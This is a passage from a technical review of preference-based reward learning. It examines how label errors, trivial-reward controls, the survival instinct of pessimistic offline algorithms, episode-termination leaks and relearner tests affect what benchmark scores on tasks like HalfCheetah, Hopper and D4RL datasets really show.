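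The Equal teacher conveys the distance between two clips' rewards more efficiently than the Oracle does. When it labels two clips equal, fitting that label pulls their learned rewards together. The Oracle has to choose one, even between clips worth 31.0 and 31.1, and fitting its label pushes the learned rewards apart. By Lee and colleagues' definition, the Oracle prefers the second clip even when the two are exactly tied.

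This may explain their most surprising result, that the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues show this only in graphs, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher and reported the numbers in *RIME*. On Quadruped, PEBBLE earned 620 with the Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. On Hammer, where a robot arm drives a screw into a wall, its success rates were 37%, 53% and 55%, in the same order.

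Each of these figures is an average of five runs, and the results vary widely. On Quadruped, Equal's lead over the Oracle is about 1.2 standard errors and Skip's is about 1.7, so either lead could be due to chance. MRN, another method in the same experiment, did slightly better with the Oracle on Quadruped and clearly better on Hammer (67%, against 44% with Equal and 52% with Skip). It seems safe to conclude that an error-free teacher isn't always the most useful, so the zero-error reference is not an upper limit. It is unclear how often other teachers beat it.

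### Filtering out wrong labels

RIME is a method for learning from faulty labels, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE. It treats a label as suspect when the current reward model confidently predicts the opposite. If the model gives the labelled choice a probability p, the loss on that label is −ln p, which is small when the two agree. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a flipped label has a loss of at least

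$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For ρ = 0.1, this is about 2.35. In principle, any label with a greater loss is wrong, but nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME takes ρ from the labels it treated as correct in the previous round. It also raises the threshold when losses vary a lot, since new behaviour can produce high losses even on correct labels. RIME leaves out labels with losses above the threshold, except that it flips and uses those where the model gives the labelled choice a probability below 1 in 1,000.

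The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. Before the first comparison, RIME therefore trains the model to predict the exploration bonus from PEBBLE's pre-training phase, which Cheng and colleagues call a warm start. On Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, PEBBLE earned 749 with 10% of labels wrong. Adding only the warm start raised this to 821, adding only the filter lowered it to 688, and RIME, which uses both, earned 909. Part of RIME's gain therefore comes from the warm start, which doesn't detect errors.

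This kind of filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong reward. If the learned reward favours moving the spoon behind the person's head, a correct label that conflicts with that reward looks like a mistake. RIME may then discard or flip the comparison that would have corrected the reward.

The following table combines several of Cheng and colleagues' experiments so that all scores in a row are based on the same number of labels. The scores are true returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for the robot-arm tasks, averaged over five runs.

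| Task and number of labels | Method | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 959 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 678 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 100% | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| | RIME | 100% | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37.5% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
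| | RIME | 56.0% | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

On Button Press, RIME and PEBBLE both succeed every time with error-free labels, so label errors account for the entire drop in success. When 20% of labels are wrong, RIME recovers 90% of the success rate that PEBBLE loses. On Walker, RIME leads PEBBLE by 316 points at the same error rate, but it already leads by 82 when all labels are correct. PEBBLE's success rate on Hammer barely falls with 10% errors because PEBBLE fails most of the time even with error-free labels. With 30% errors, RIME does no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. RIME's results on Hammer vary widely at the lower error rates, with standard deviations of 44 percentage points at 10% and 48 at 20%.

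Cheng and colleagues plot the true-reward policy as an upper bound but report no numbers for it. Because returns on Walker and Quadruped cannot exceed 1,000, learning the reward instead of using the true one lowers the return by at most 41 for RIME on Walker and at most 380 for PEBBLE on Quadruped.

The paper's main comparisons use more labels at higher error rates, which makes the effect of errors look smaller. On Hammer, RIME received 20,000 labels at an error rate of 10% and 80,000 at 30%, and its success rate rose from 46.5% to 58.5%. With 20,000 labels at both error rates, it fell from 46.5% to 1.8%. Adding labels may be sensible in practice, but measuring how much of the gap comes from label errors requires the same number of labels with and without errors.

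Error-free tests can also favour a method that does worse when some labels are wrong. With the Oracle's error-free labels, MRN beat PEBBLE on Walker (914 to 877), Quadruped (683 to 620) and Hammer (67% to 37%). Averaged over the five error rates in the main experiments, PEBBLE beat MRN on Walker (692 to 537), Quadruped (209 to 140) and Hammer (26% to 6%). Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to need few labels rely too heavily on each label being correct.

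At a 50% error rate on Walker, the labels are random and contain no information about the task. RIME still earned 217 with 10,000 such labels. PEBBLE's 230 in the table, from 500 labels with 30% errors, may therefore depend little on the information in the labels.

### Which labels are wrong

Random flips are the easiest errors to simulate, but people are more likely to confuse clips that look alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests RIME with eight other error patterns. Some of its simulated teachers err on similar clips, or on clips in which the robot's joint forces differ widely. Others err where the learned reward predicts a near-tie, and "hybrid" teachers combine two patterns. The reference is random flips at the same rate, so the results show which errors do more damage, but not how much errors reduce return in total.

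At an error rate of 10%, the mean return was lower with patterned errors than with random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%), which covered eight error patterns on three locomotion tasks. On Quadruped, it fell from 575 to 326 when the errors fell on pairs that were both similar and close in predicted reward. But at an error rate of 20%, the mean return was lower in only 11 of the 24 comparisons. A drop from 652 to 642 also counts the same as a large one, and all eight comparisons on a task share one set of five runs with random flips, so if those runs happened to go well, every other pattern would look harmful on that task.

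Errors on near-ties are hard for RIME to catch because it accepts labels whose loss is below a threshold. When the model gives both clips a probability of 50%, either label has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, so RIME accepts a wrong label on such a pair. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, RIME scored 473 when 30% of labels were flipped at random and 182 when the same share was flipped on near-ties.

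Other error patterns did less harm than random flips on some tasks. On Walker with 30% errors, RIME earned 363 with random flips and 625 when the errors followed joint forces. The researchers suggest that a regular pattern is easier for the filter to recognise. They also suggest that errors on similar clips matter less because the clips have similar rewards. On Hammer, however, 10% errors on similar clips reduced the return to 1,378, compared with 4,058 for random flips.

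Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME on Walker, rather than 363, with the same 30% random flips and 1,000 labels. The difference is too large to be chance. Results from different papers are hard to compare because a method's apparent robustness can depend so much on the details of an experiment.

The 2026 study also finds that RIME was the best of four methods in 6% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. The other three have no step for detecting label errors. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME's filter seems to help on Walker and Quadruped but to be of little use on HalfCheetah.

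The clearest evidence that the error rate alone is a poor measure comes from teachers whose errors were not programmed. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of models that process images and text, to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model was wrong in 45.8% of cases, and the policy trained on its labels scored −201. With labels flipped at random at the same rate, the policy scored −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical pictures, so the learned reward was still right about the clear cases. With a larger model that erred in 7.0% of cases, the policy trained on the model's labels did worse, scoring −158 compared with −22 for random flips. For the larger models, each result comes from a single run.

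### When people disagree with the benchmark

Experiments with human labels usually have no zero-error reference, because the experimenter can't make people agree with the benchmark's reward. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, start from existing human comparisons and flip 10%, 20% or 40% of them at random. In their "0%" condition, they add no errors of their own.

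If people contradict the benchmark reward on a share h of the pairs, random flips at rate ε produce a total error rate of

$$h + \varepsilon - 2h\varepsilon$$

Suppose h is 25%, a rate at which labellers disagreed with each other in earlier work that Rajaram and colleagues cite. The 0%, 20% and 40% conditions then have actual error rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. If h were above 50%, random flips would bring the labels closer to the benchmark reward.

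The SARA method puts all preferred clips in one group and all rejected clips in another, instead of fitting the individual choices. It then trains a network to produce different summaries of the two groups. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the preferred group. A few mislabelled clips change this summary only slightly, but the method discards which clip beat which, so a poor clip that beat a worse one counts as preferred.

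Every policy learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with eight runs per condition. Averaging the published scores over six locomotion and kitchen tasks gives 76.2 for the true-reward policy. SARA scores 77.8 with the original human labels, 77.7 when 20% of the labels are flipped and 70.7 when 40% are flipped. Preference Transformer, which fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, scores 76.8, 67.0 and 61.2 in the same three conditions. On average, neither method scored below the true-reward policy when it learned from the original labels, and flipping labels lowered SARA's score much less than Preference Transformer's.

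Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's overall advantage is statistically significant. Their test compares scores across 24 combinations of task and error rate, which aren't independent because each task appears four times. It also tests whether SARA scores higher, not whether errors lower its score less. The averages above support the claim of robustness more directly, but they cover only six tasks.

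Matching the true-reward policy's score is also weaker evidence of a good learned reward than it seems. On one task, with a one-legged robot, Preference Transformer's rewards for individual steps had a correlation of −0.09 with the benchmark's rewards, yet the policy trained on them scored 89.6, against 80.8 for the true-reward policy. The learned reward may have been useful in a way that this correlation doesn't measure, or the recorded behaviour may have been so good that the reward hardly mattered.

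Cheng and colleagues asked five students, who had no knowledge of robotics and knew only that a one-legged robot should do backflips, to compare clips of it. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted the benchmark reward function, which experts had written for the task, yet RIME trained the robot to do consecutive backflips from 100 such labels. Cheng and colleagues count RIME as having failed on HalfCheetah when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, even with 10,000 labels. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that the students' disagreements with the expert reward were not random.

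The students' disagreements with the simulated teacher could have been ordinary mistakes on near-ties, like those of the small Qwen model. The students could also have judged something that the experts' formula leaves out, such as whether the landing looked controlled. Or they may have considered what would happen after the clip ended. A robot that is moving fast but about to fall may earn more reward over two seconds than one moving slowly but steadily, yet earn less over a whole episode. A person who prefers the steady robot would then contradict the simulated teacher but agree with the true reward over the whole episode.

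Researchers could separate these explanations by having several people label the same pairs and plotting how often their labels disagree with the benchmark against the gap in true reward. Careless mistakes should differ from person to person, and confusion between similar clips should fade as the gap grows. If most people prefer the clip with the lower true reward even when the gap is large, the benchmark reward is the more likely cause of the disagreement. Letting people watch the full episode would show whether the clips were too short.

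If the labels that disagree with the benchmark reward are mistakes, filtering them out brings the policy closer to what people want. If the benchmark reward is wrong, the same filtering can raise the measured return while removing the preferences that the method was supposed to learn. Disagreement does not always lower the measured return, however. It did not in 2017 with the human labels for the four-legged robot Ant.

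## When does a policy score well whatever the reward?

A high true return is evidence for a learned reward only if a policy trained on a useless reward would score lower. The trivial-reward control tests this by training a policy in the same way on zeros, a constant or random numbers. Suppose the policy trained on the learned reward scores 900 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 920. If a policy trained on zeros scores 100, the learned reward accounts for 800 of the 900 points. If the policy trained on zeros scores 890, the learned reward may have added nothing, since the ten-point gap could easily be noise.

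The control matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try actions of its own. The recordings may already contain good behaviour, and an algorithm that stays close to them can learn it without any reward.

### Removing the rewards from a benchmark

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this control on D4RL, a widely used collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They made two versions of each dataset, one with every reward set to zero and one with every reward set to the dataset's average. They tried four common algorithms and tabulated the results for one, Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), with three runs per score. The table below gives 8 of their 17 rows. The last word of most dataset names describes the policy that recorded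 the data.

| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0% |
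| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0% |
| Hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0% |

The degradation percentage measures how much return the policy loses without the true reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(J_{true} - J_{best},\, 0)}{J_{true} - J_{worst}} \times 100\%$$

J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest of the three scores obtained without the true reward. In flow-merge, a simulation of traffic joining a motorway, J_best is 117.0 and J_worst is 85.2. The degradation is (160.3 − 117.0)/(160.3 − 85.2) = 43.3/75.1, or 57.7%, so the true reward clearly matters on this task. The 117.0 evidently belongs to a policy that acts at random, and both trivial-reward policies scored lower.

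The reward hardly matters on Hopper. Degradation is zero on four of the five datasets and 1.2% on the fifth, and a constant reward often led to a slightly higher return than the true reward. On the four HalfCheetah datasets recorded by policies better than random, degradation ranges from 0% to 11.4%.

Shin and colleagues kept only tasks with a degradation above 20%, to leave room for a learned reward to improve on a trivial one. They selected five: two mazes, flow-merge, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, where a robot arm moves objects in a kitchen. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and HalfCheetah-random's degradation works out at 19.98%. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, set the threshold at 25%, which would have excluded that task. The kitchen rows are also hard to rely on. On Kitchen-mixed, the average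 reward led to a score of 0.5 and the true reward to 0.3, so the degradation should be zero, but the table lists 16.7%.

### What the control does to a published score

For most of the 17 datasets, Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from an error-free teacher's comparisons. They normalised the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the true-reward policy scores 100. Scoring the better of the two trivial-reward policies on the same scale shows how much the learned rewards contributed. The teacher compared either randomly chosen clips ("random pairs") or clips on which several reward models disagreed ("chosen pairs").

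| Dataset | Better trivial reward | Learned reward, random pairs | Learned reward, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 12.8 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11.5 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80.0 | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97.5 | 102.2 | 103.0 |
| Hopper-medium | 103.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 108.0 | 97.8 | 98.4 |

Without the first column, the scores of 93.5 in the maze and 93.6 on Hopper-medium look equally good. The learned reward accounted for most of the difference between a poor policy and a good one in the maze, but on Hopper-medium, replacing it with a constant would have raised the score by ten points. That increase may be noise, since each score comes from three runs, but there is no sign that the learned reward helped on Hopper-medium.

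The control also helps interpret a small study in which six participants compared clips from the medium-sized maze to teach the robot where to go. The best method reached a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. The trivial rewards led to returns of 30.5 and 34.5, so the participants' answers must have provided some information about the goal.

### When the reference policy is poor

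The highest score in the table, 113.7 on HalfCheetah-random, is weak evidence that the robot learned to run. On this task, normalised scores of 0 and 100 correspond to returns of −285.8 and 11.0. The reward is forward speed minus a penalty for the force the robot applies, so a robot that lay still would get a return of about 0 and a normalised score of 96. A score of 113.7 corresponds to a return of about 52, whereas the same algorithm reached 4,096 when it learned from the medium dataset. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which gives outlying runs less weight. By that measure, the same policy scores 101.6.

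The 80.0 for a trivial reward probably arises because a policy that imitates random movements averages them into weak ones, which use less force.

When the data come only from experts, a policy can score badly whatever the reward. Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance with such data, but their scores for HalfCheetah and Hopper don't support this. On HalfCheetah-expert, the true-reward policy earned 467.8, about a ninth of its score on medium data and less than a twentieth of the 10,000 that counts as good. On Hopper, it also scored lower with expert data than with medium data (571.7 against 1,152.1). A degradation of 0% on these two expert datasets therefore means that two policies did about equally badly. They probably did badly because experts visit few states, so a small mistake takes the policy to a state the data don't cover.

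A small gap between the true-reward policy and the trivial-reward control can therefore mean either that the task is easy without a reward or that the algorithm can't learn it even with the true reward, and the raw returns show which.

### How an algorithm turns into an imitator

AWR looks at each recorded action and asks whether the return that followed it, G, was higher than usual for that state. If V(s) is the average return from state s, the policy learns to copy the action with a weight of

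$$\exp\left(\frac{G - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ sets how strongly the weight depends on the return. With λ = 1, an action that did better than average by 2 gets a weight of about 7.4, and an average action gets a weight of 1. If every reward is zero, G and V(s) are both zero and every action gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then copies the recordings indiscriminately, which is ordinary imitation (behavioural cloning). On good recordings, that produces a good policy. Other offline algorithms, such as BCQ, keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour in other ways.

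Unlike a zero reward, a nonzero constant reward can make the return G depend on how long an episode lasts. With a reward of 1 per step, G is the number of steps left. Suppose one recording continues for 100 steps after the same state and another continues for 60. The average is 80, so with λ = 20 the action in the first recording gets a weight of 2.7 and the action in the second gets 0.37. If the episode ends when the robot falls over, AWR favours the actions that kept the robot upright longer.

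The effect is clear on Hopper-random, where the zero reward, which allows only imitation, led to a return of 29.1. The constant reward led to 129.8, slightly more than the 123.3 from the true reward. A constant contains no information about hopping, so the extra return must come from episode length. The constant reward did better than the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets and on three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where episodes always last 1,000 steps.

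The HalfCheetah results also suggest how noisy the returns are. The two trivial rewards should have much the same effect when all episodes are equally long, but on the medium-expert dataset they led to returns of 401.7 and 560.5. The true-reward policy beat the better of them by only 109.4, less than the gap between them, so the 11.4% degradation on that dataset could easily be due to chance.

### The survival instinct

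A policy trained on a useless reward can do better than the recordings, which imitation can't explain. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) observed this repeatedly in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and traced it to pessimism, a common feature of offline algorithms. The algorithm has to guess the value of any action that wasn't recorded in a given state, and a policy that maximises these guesses will choose the ones that are too high. Pessimistic algorithms therefore assign low values to actions that lead outside the data. This pushes the policy to stay in recorded situations for the whole episode, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

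They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. Write r̃ for whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong, and let c be a cost of 1 for each action that the data don't cover. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0$$

In the hallway with three doors, negating the true reward gives −3 for room A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so an unconstrained policy goes to C, with a regret of 3. If the recordings contain only visits to A and B, a pessimistic policy avoids C and picks B, with a regret of 1. If they contain only visits to A, the pessimistic policy picks A whatever the reward, so its regret is 0.

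Li and colleagues call data positively biased when every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also has a high true return. They guarantee that a policy learned from such data with enough pessimism is nearly optimal even with a wrong reward, provided the data also cover what an optimal policy would do.

Recordings from an optimal policy have the bias, since following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Poor recordings can have it too, if better episodes last longer. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to whatever follows the end of a short recording, so its policy heads for the key. It did so even when trained with zero, random or negated rewards, while a policy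 that imitated the same recordings failed.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets, with ten runs per condition. For Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The table gives average episode lengths for two of the algorithms, ATAC and CQL.

| Dataset and algorithm | Recordings | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward, falls removed | Negated reward, falls removed |
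|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 959 |
| Hopper-medium, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Walker2d-medium, CQL | 840 | 991 | 130 | 105 | 322 |

A robot can learn to stay upright even when its reward is the negative of the true one. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for each step the robot remains standing, so the negated reward punishes standing. At −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, standing forever is worth −100. If the data show that nothing follows a fall, then falling is worth 0 from that point on, and the policy should fall at once. Li and colleagues therefore removed the steps in which the robot falls. A pessimistic algorithm can then assume that falling, which is now outside the data, is worth less than −100, and so keep the robot standing.

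Removing the falls affects the results by itself, so the fair comparison is between the last three columns. On Hopper-random, ATAC's episodes lengthen from 79 steps with the true reward to 714 with zeros, but removing the falls while keeping the true reward already lengthens them to 567. The difference between 567 and 714 is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. CQL also collapses on Walker2d with the true reward once the falls are removed, so the wrong rewards aren't the cause.

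Staying upright is also only part of the task. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points in bonuses, roughly a third of a good Hopper score. Li and colleagues' scores on the true reward still support their main claim. On Hopper-random, Hopper-medium and Walker2d-medium, ATAC and PSPI, another strongly pessimistic algorithm, generally did well with wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true one. On expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards.

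The failures also fit the theory. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies, wrong rewards usually led to worse performance than the true one. There are many ways to stay within such varied data, and only some of them are good. On the HalfCheetah datasets without purely expert data, wrong rewards in most cases led at best to about the same performance as imitation.

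The results look somewhat better than a user could expect, because Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism using the true reward. For every algorithm but one, which has no such setting, they chose the setting with the highest true score separately for each dataset and reward. They tried at most four settings and reported fresh runs, so tuning can't account for all of the results, but the true reward still had some influence on the "zero-reward" policies.

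Li and colleagues also trained policies on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, each with 110 recordings, 100 of them from a scripted policy with added noise. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as imitation did. For this experiment, the researchers changed the benchmark so that an episode ends when the robot succeeds. In the original version, all episodes last 500 steps, and the researchers say that data from it generally have no positive bias. How episodes end can therefore determine whether a benchmark tests the reward.

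To measure the problem, they propose a score based on three controls:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{zero}, J_{random}, J_{negated}),\, 0\right)}$$

J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is 3,200 and the worst of the three controls earns 2,400, the estimated bias is 3,200/(3,200 − 2,400) = 4. If the worst control matches J*, the estimated bias is infinite, as it was for ATAC on the Hopper and Walker2d expert datasets. Shin and colleagues' degradation percentage uses the best result obtained without the true reward, so a single lucky control is enough to disqualify a dataset. Li and colleagues' estimate uses the worst result, so the bias looks large only if all three controls do well. Shin and colleagues' measure is therefore safer for choosing a test of reward learning.

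### When the end of an episode gives the task away

The same leak exists in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy learns by trial and error. If falling ends the episode, a constant positive reward encourages the policy to stay upright, and a constant negative reward encourages it to fall.

Preferences between clips of equal length can't determine whether a learned reward favors long or short episodes, because adding the same number to the reward of every step leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. If a learned reward gives 0.8 per step for running and 0.2 for standing, subtracting 1 gives −0.2 and −0.8, which fits the labels exactly as well. The robot should stay up and run under the first version, but if falling ends the episode, it does best under the second by falling over immediately. A policy's score may therefore depend on a constant that the labels don't determine.

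*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses two tiny tasks to expose this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every step earns a true reward of 1, so the agent should keep alternating. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so it should end the episode as soon as possible. An algorithm that inherently tends to prolong episodes looks perfect on the first task and terrible on the second.

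Of three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third showed the reverse pattern. An experiment using only one of these tasks would have made GAIL look either as good as the expert or worse than random, depending on the implementation.

In the same test, the preference-learning algorithm of Christiano and colleagues performed at expert level in some of its 15 runs and at random level in others. All clips had the same length and every step had the same true reward, so every comparison was a tie. The reward network therefore learned nothing and kept its random starting values. In some runs, those values happened to favour the right behaviour, and the policy got a perfect score.

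When episodes can end early, it makes sense to run the control with both a positive and a negative constant reward, because zero alone would miss this leak.

### Choosing tasks where the reward matters

Fixing the length of every episode removes the clue from termination. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. The episode normally ends when the pole tips too far, but in their version it always lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing all the way round. Fixing the length wouldn't have been enough for the D4RL datasets, because the recordings also have to contain behaviour that is wrong for the task. HalfCheetah's episodes already have a fixed length, yet a policy trained on medium data with a constant reward scores 97.5% of the way from a random policy to the true-reward policy.

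Shin and colleagues found that trivial rewards did much worse on datasets recorded by random policies or for many different tasks, although Hopper-random and a second traffic simulation were exceptions. In the mazes, the recordings show a ball travelling to random destinations, so imitating them doesn't lead the ball to any particular one.

An even stronger test uses the same recordings for opposite tasks. From 1,000 random CartPole episodes, Shin and colleagues learned one reward for swinging the pole clockwise and another for swinging it anticlockwise. The first policy swung clockwise for an average of 128.2 steps, and the second anticlockwise for 190.4. A policy that ignored its reward would behave the same way in both tasks. Since an episode has only 200 steps and the pole can't swing both ways at once, its scores on the two tasks could total at most 200. The actual total was 318.6, so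 even without a separate control, the learned rewards must have affected the policies' behavior.

DERAIL uses small tasks that each test for one weakness. Freire and colleagues published them in the seals repository. All except the EarlyTerm pair run for a fixed number of steps. One task, InitShift, is a tree with four end points, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2. The demonstrator starts at the root and always goes to the 2, but the learner starts on the other branch, where it must choose between 1 and −1. The demonstrations don't help with that choice, and the algorithms that relied on them failed. The preference learner succeeded because it could compare outcomes on its own branch. Such a task can expose an algorithm that only imitates the demonstrator, but it is too simple to show whether a learned reward would work for a robot.

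Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided D4RL because of the survival instinct. They mainly used 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with recordings from a policy that explored without any task reward. Some of these tasks are opposites, so no policy that ignored the preferences could do both. Their method scored 920 out of 1,000 when a two-legged runner had to walk forwards and 983 when it had to walk backwards.

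The five earlier methods that Yang and colleagues compared with their own are harder to judge. On the tasks with a two-legged walker, these five methods got almost the same scores, at 199 to 220 for walking, 395 to 437 for standing and 89 to 96 for running. The recordings may have been too poor for any of them to do better, or the policies may have depended so little on the preferences that it didn't matter how each method used them. Training a policy on the same data with every reward set to zero would help to decide between these explanations. The closest control in the main experiments is a version of Yang and colleagues' method with the weight on the preferences set to zero. The full method beat this version on the two walking tasks where they compared them, but we can't infer anything about the other five methods from that result.

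The close match between learned and true rewards in *Subspace Inference* (2026) needs the same check. So does the result for the one-legged robot in Rajaram and colleagues' experiments (2025), which did well with a reward almost uncorrelated with the benchmark's. The survival instinct or the lengths of the recordings could explain that result. The control is easy to add to offline experiments because it needs no labels and only one more training run per seed.

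### When insensitivity to the reward is useful

For someone who wants a working robot, it may be an advantage that the reward hardly matters. Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. A user with good recordings can get by with a rough reward, and wrong labels do less damage. This also reverses the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. Varied data allow a better policy when the reward is right, but they leave more room for a wrong reward to do harm.

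Li and colleagues see a particular use where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, such as in medicine. In a test with simulated robots, they deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, earned a reward of 0.58 with a safety cost of 0.94 in a navigation task, compared with 0.71 and 0.98 for the best of the specialised safety algorithms. ATAC did much worse on a task where the robot moves in circles, with a safety cost of 2.79 compared with 0.69.

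The benefit depends on whether the recordings already show what the user wants. If they don't, even the right reward may fail to change the policy's behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct a social bias in the recordings. Shin and colleagues wanted robots that adapt to individual users, for instance by taking a longer route around an area the user wants them to avoid. A policy that does equally well with any reward can't learn to take that route from the user's preferences.

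## Does the reward still work for a new policy or in a changed environment?

The policy trained alongside a learned reward, called the sampler, can score well even if a new policy trained on the frozen reward, called a relearner, does poorly. To test whether a reward can be reused, researchers therefore train relearners and score them on the true reward.

### Why a sampler can succeed with a bad reward

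Collecting labels during training corrects many of the reward's errors. If the reward is too high for some useless behaviour, the sampler soon adopts that behaviour, the labeller sees clips of it, and the next fit lowers its reward. Errors remain for states the sampler doesn't visit, because nobody compares clips of them.

In the hallway with three doors, suppose the sampler enters room A 98% of the time and rooms B and C 1% of the time each. A randomly drawn pair of episodes contains both B and C with a probability of 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.02%, so 2,000 comparisons would include 0.4 such pairs on average. The labels show that A is best, but probably not whether B is better than C. The sampler still does well because it almost always enters A.

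A relearner would also go to A, because the hallway takes only one step. In a longer task, a new policy starts out badly and has to pass through states the sampler stopped visiting long ago. It may reach a state where the reward is far too high and stay there, or the reward may differ so little between bad and slightly better behaviour that the policy never improves.

In a simple example, a robot has to walk down a corridor of ten squares, and the true reward rises from 1 on the first square to 10 on the last. Early clips all come from squares 1 to 5. The reward network learns to rank these squares, which gets the sampler to square 5. Later clips come mostly from squares 6 to 10. If the network fits them at the expense of the early squares, the final reward might still be 9 and 10 on the last two squares but about 3 on each of the first five. This doesn't affect the sampler, which is already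 at the far end. But a new policy starts on square 1, where moving forward no longer raises the reward. The new policy has only the final reward to learn from, while the sampler learned from a series of rewards, each good enough for the stage it had reached.

### Longer sampler training in HalfCheetah

McKinney and colleagues tested relearners on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A simulated teacher, whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. Between rounds, the sampler kept training on the latest reward. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round) and kept the number of comparisons the same.

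Each budget was tested with ten learned rewards and five new policies, called relearners, trained on each reward, for a total of 50 relearning runs per budget. Samplers with larger budgets earned higher true returns, but relearners earned lower true returns the longer the sampler had trained. An experimenter who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the largest budget, although it produced worse rewards for new policies.

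A difference in the clips may explain this. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while the clips from a run with 1 million steps covered the range of true rewards much better. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to policies that couldn't run yet. This hypothesis would be easy to test by replacing some of the good clips in an 8-million-step run with clips of poor running. If the relearners then did better with the same number of comparisons, the choice of clips was probably the cause.

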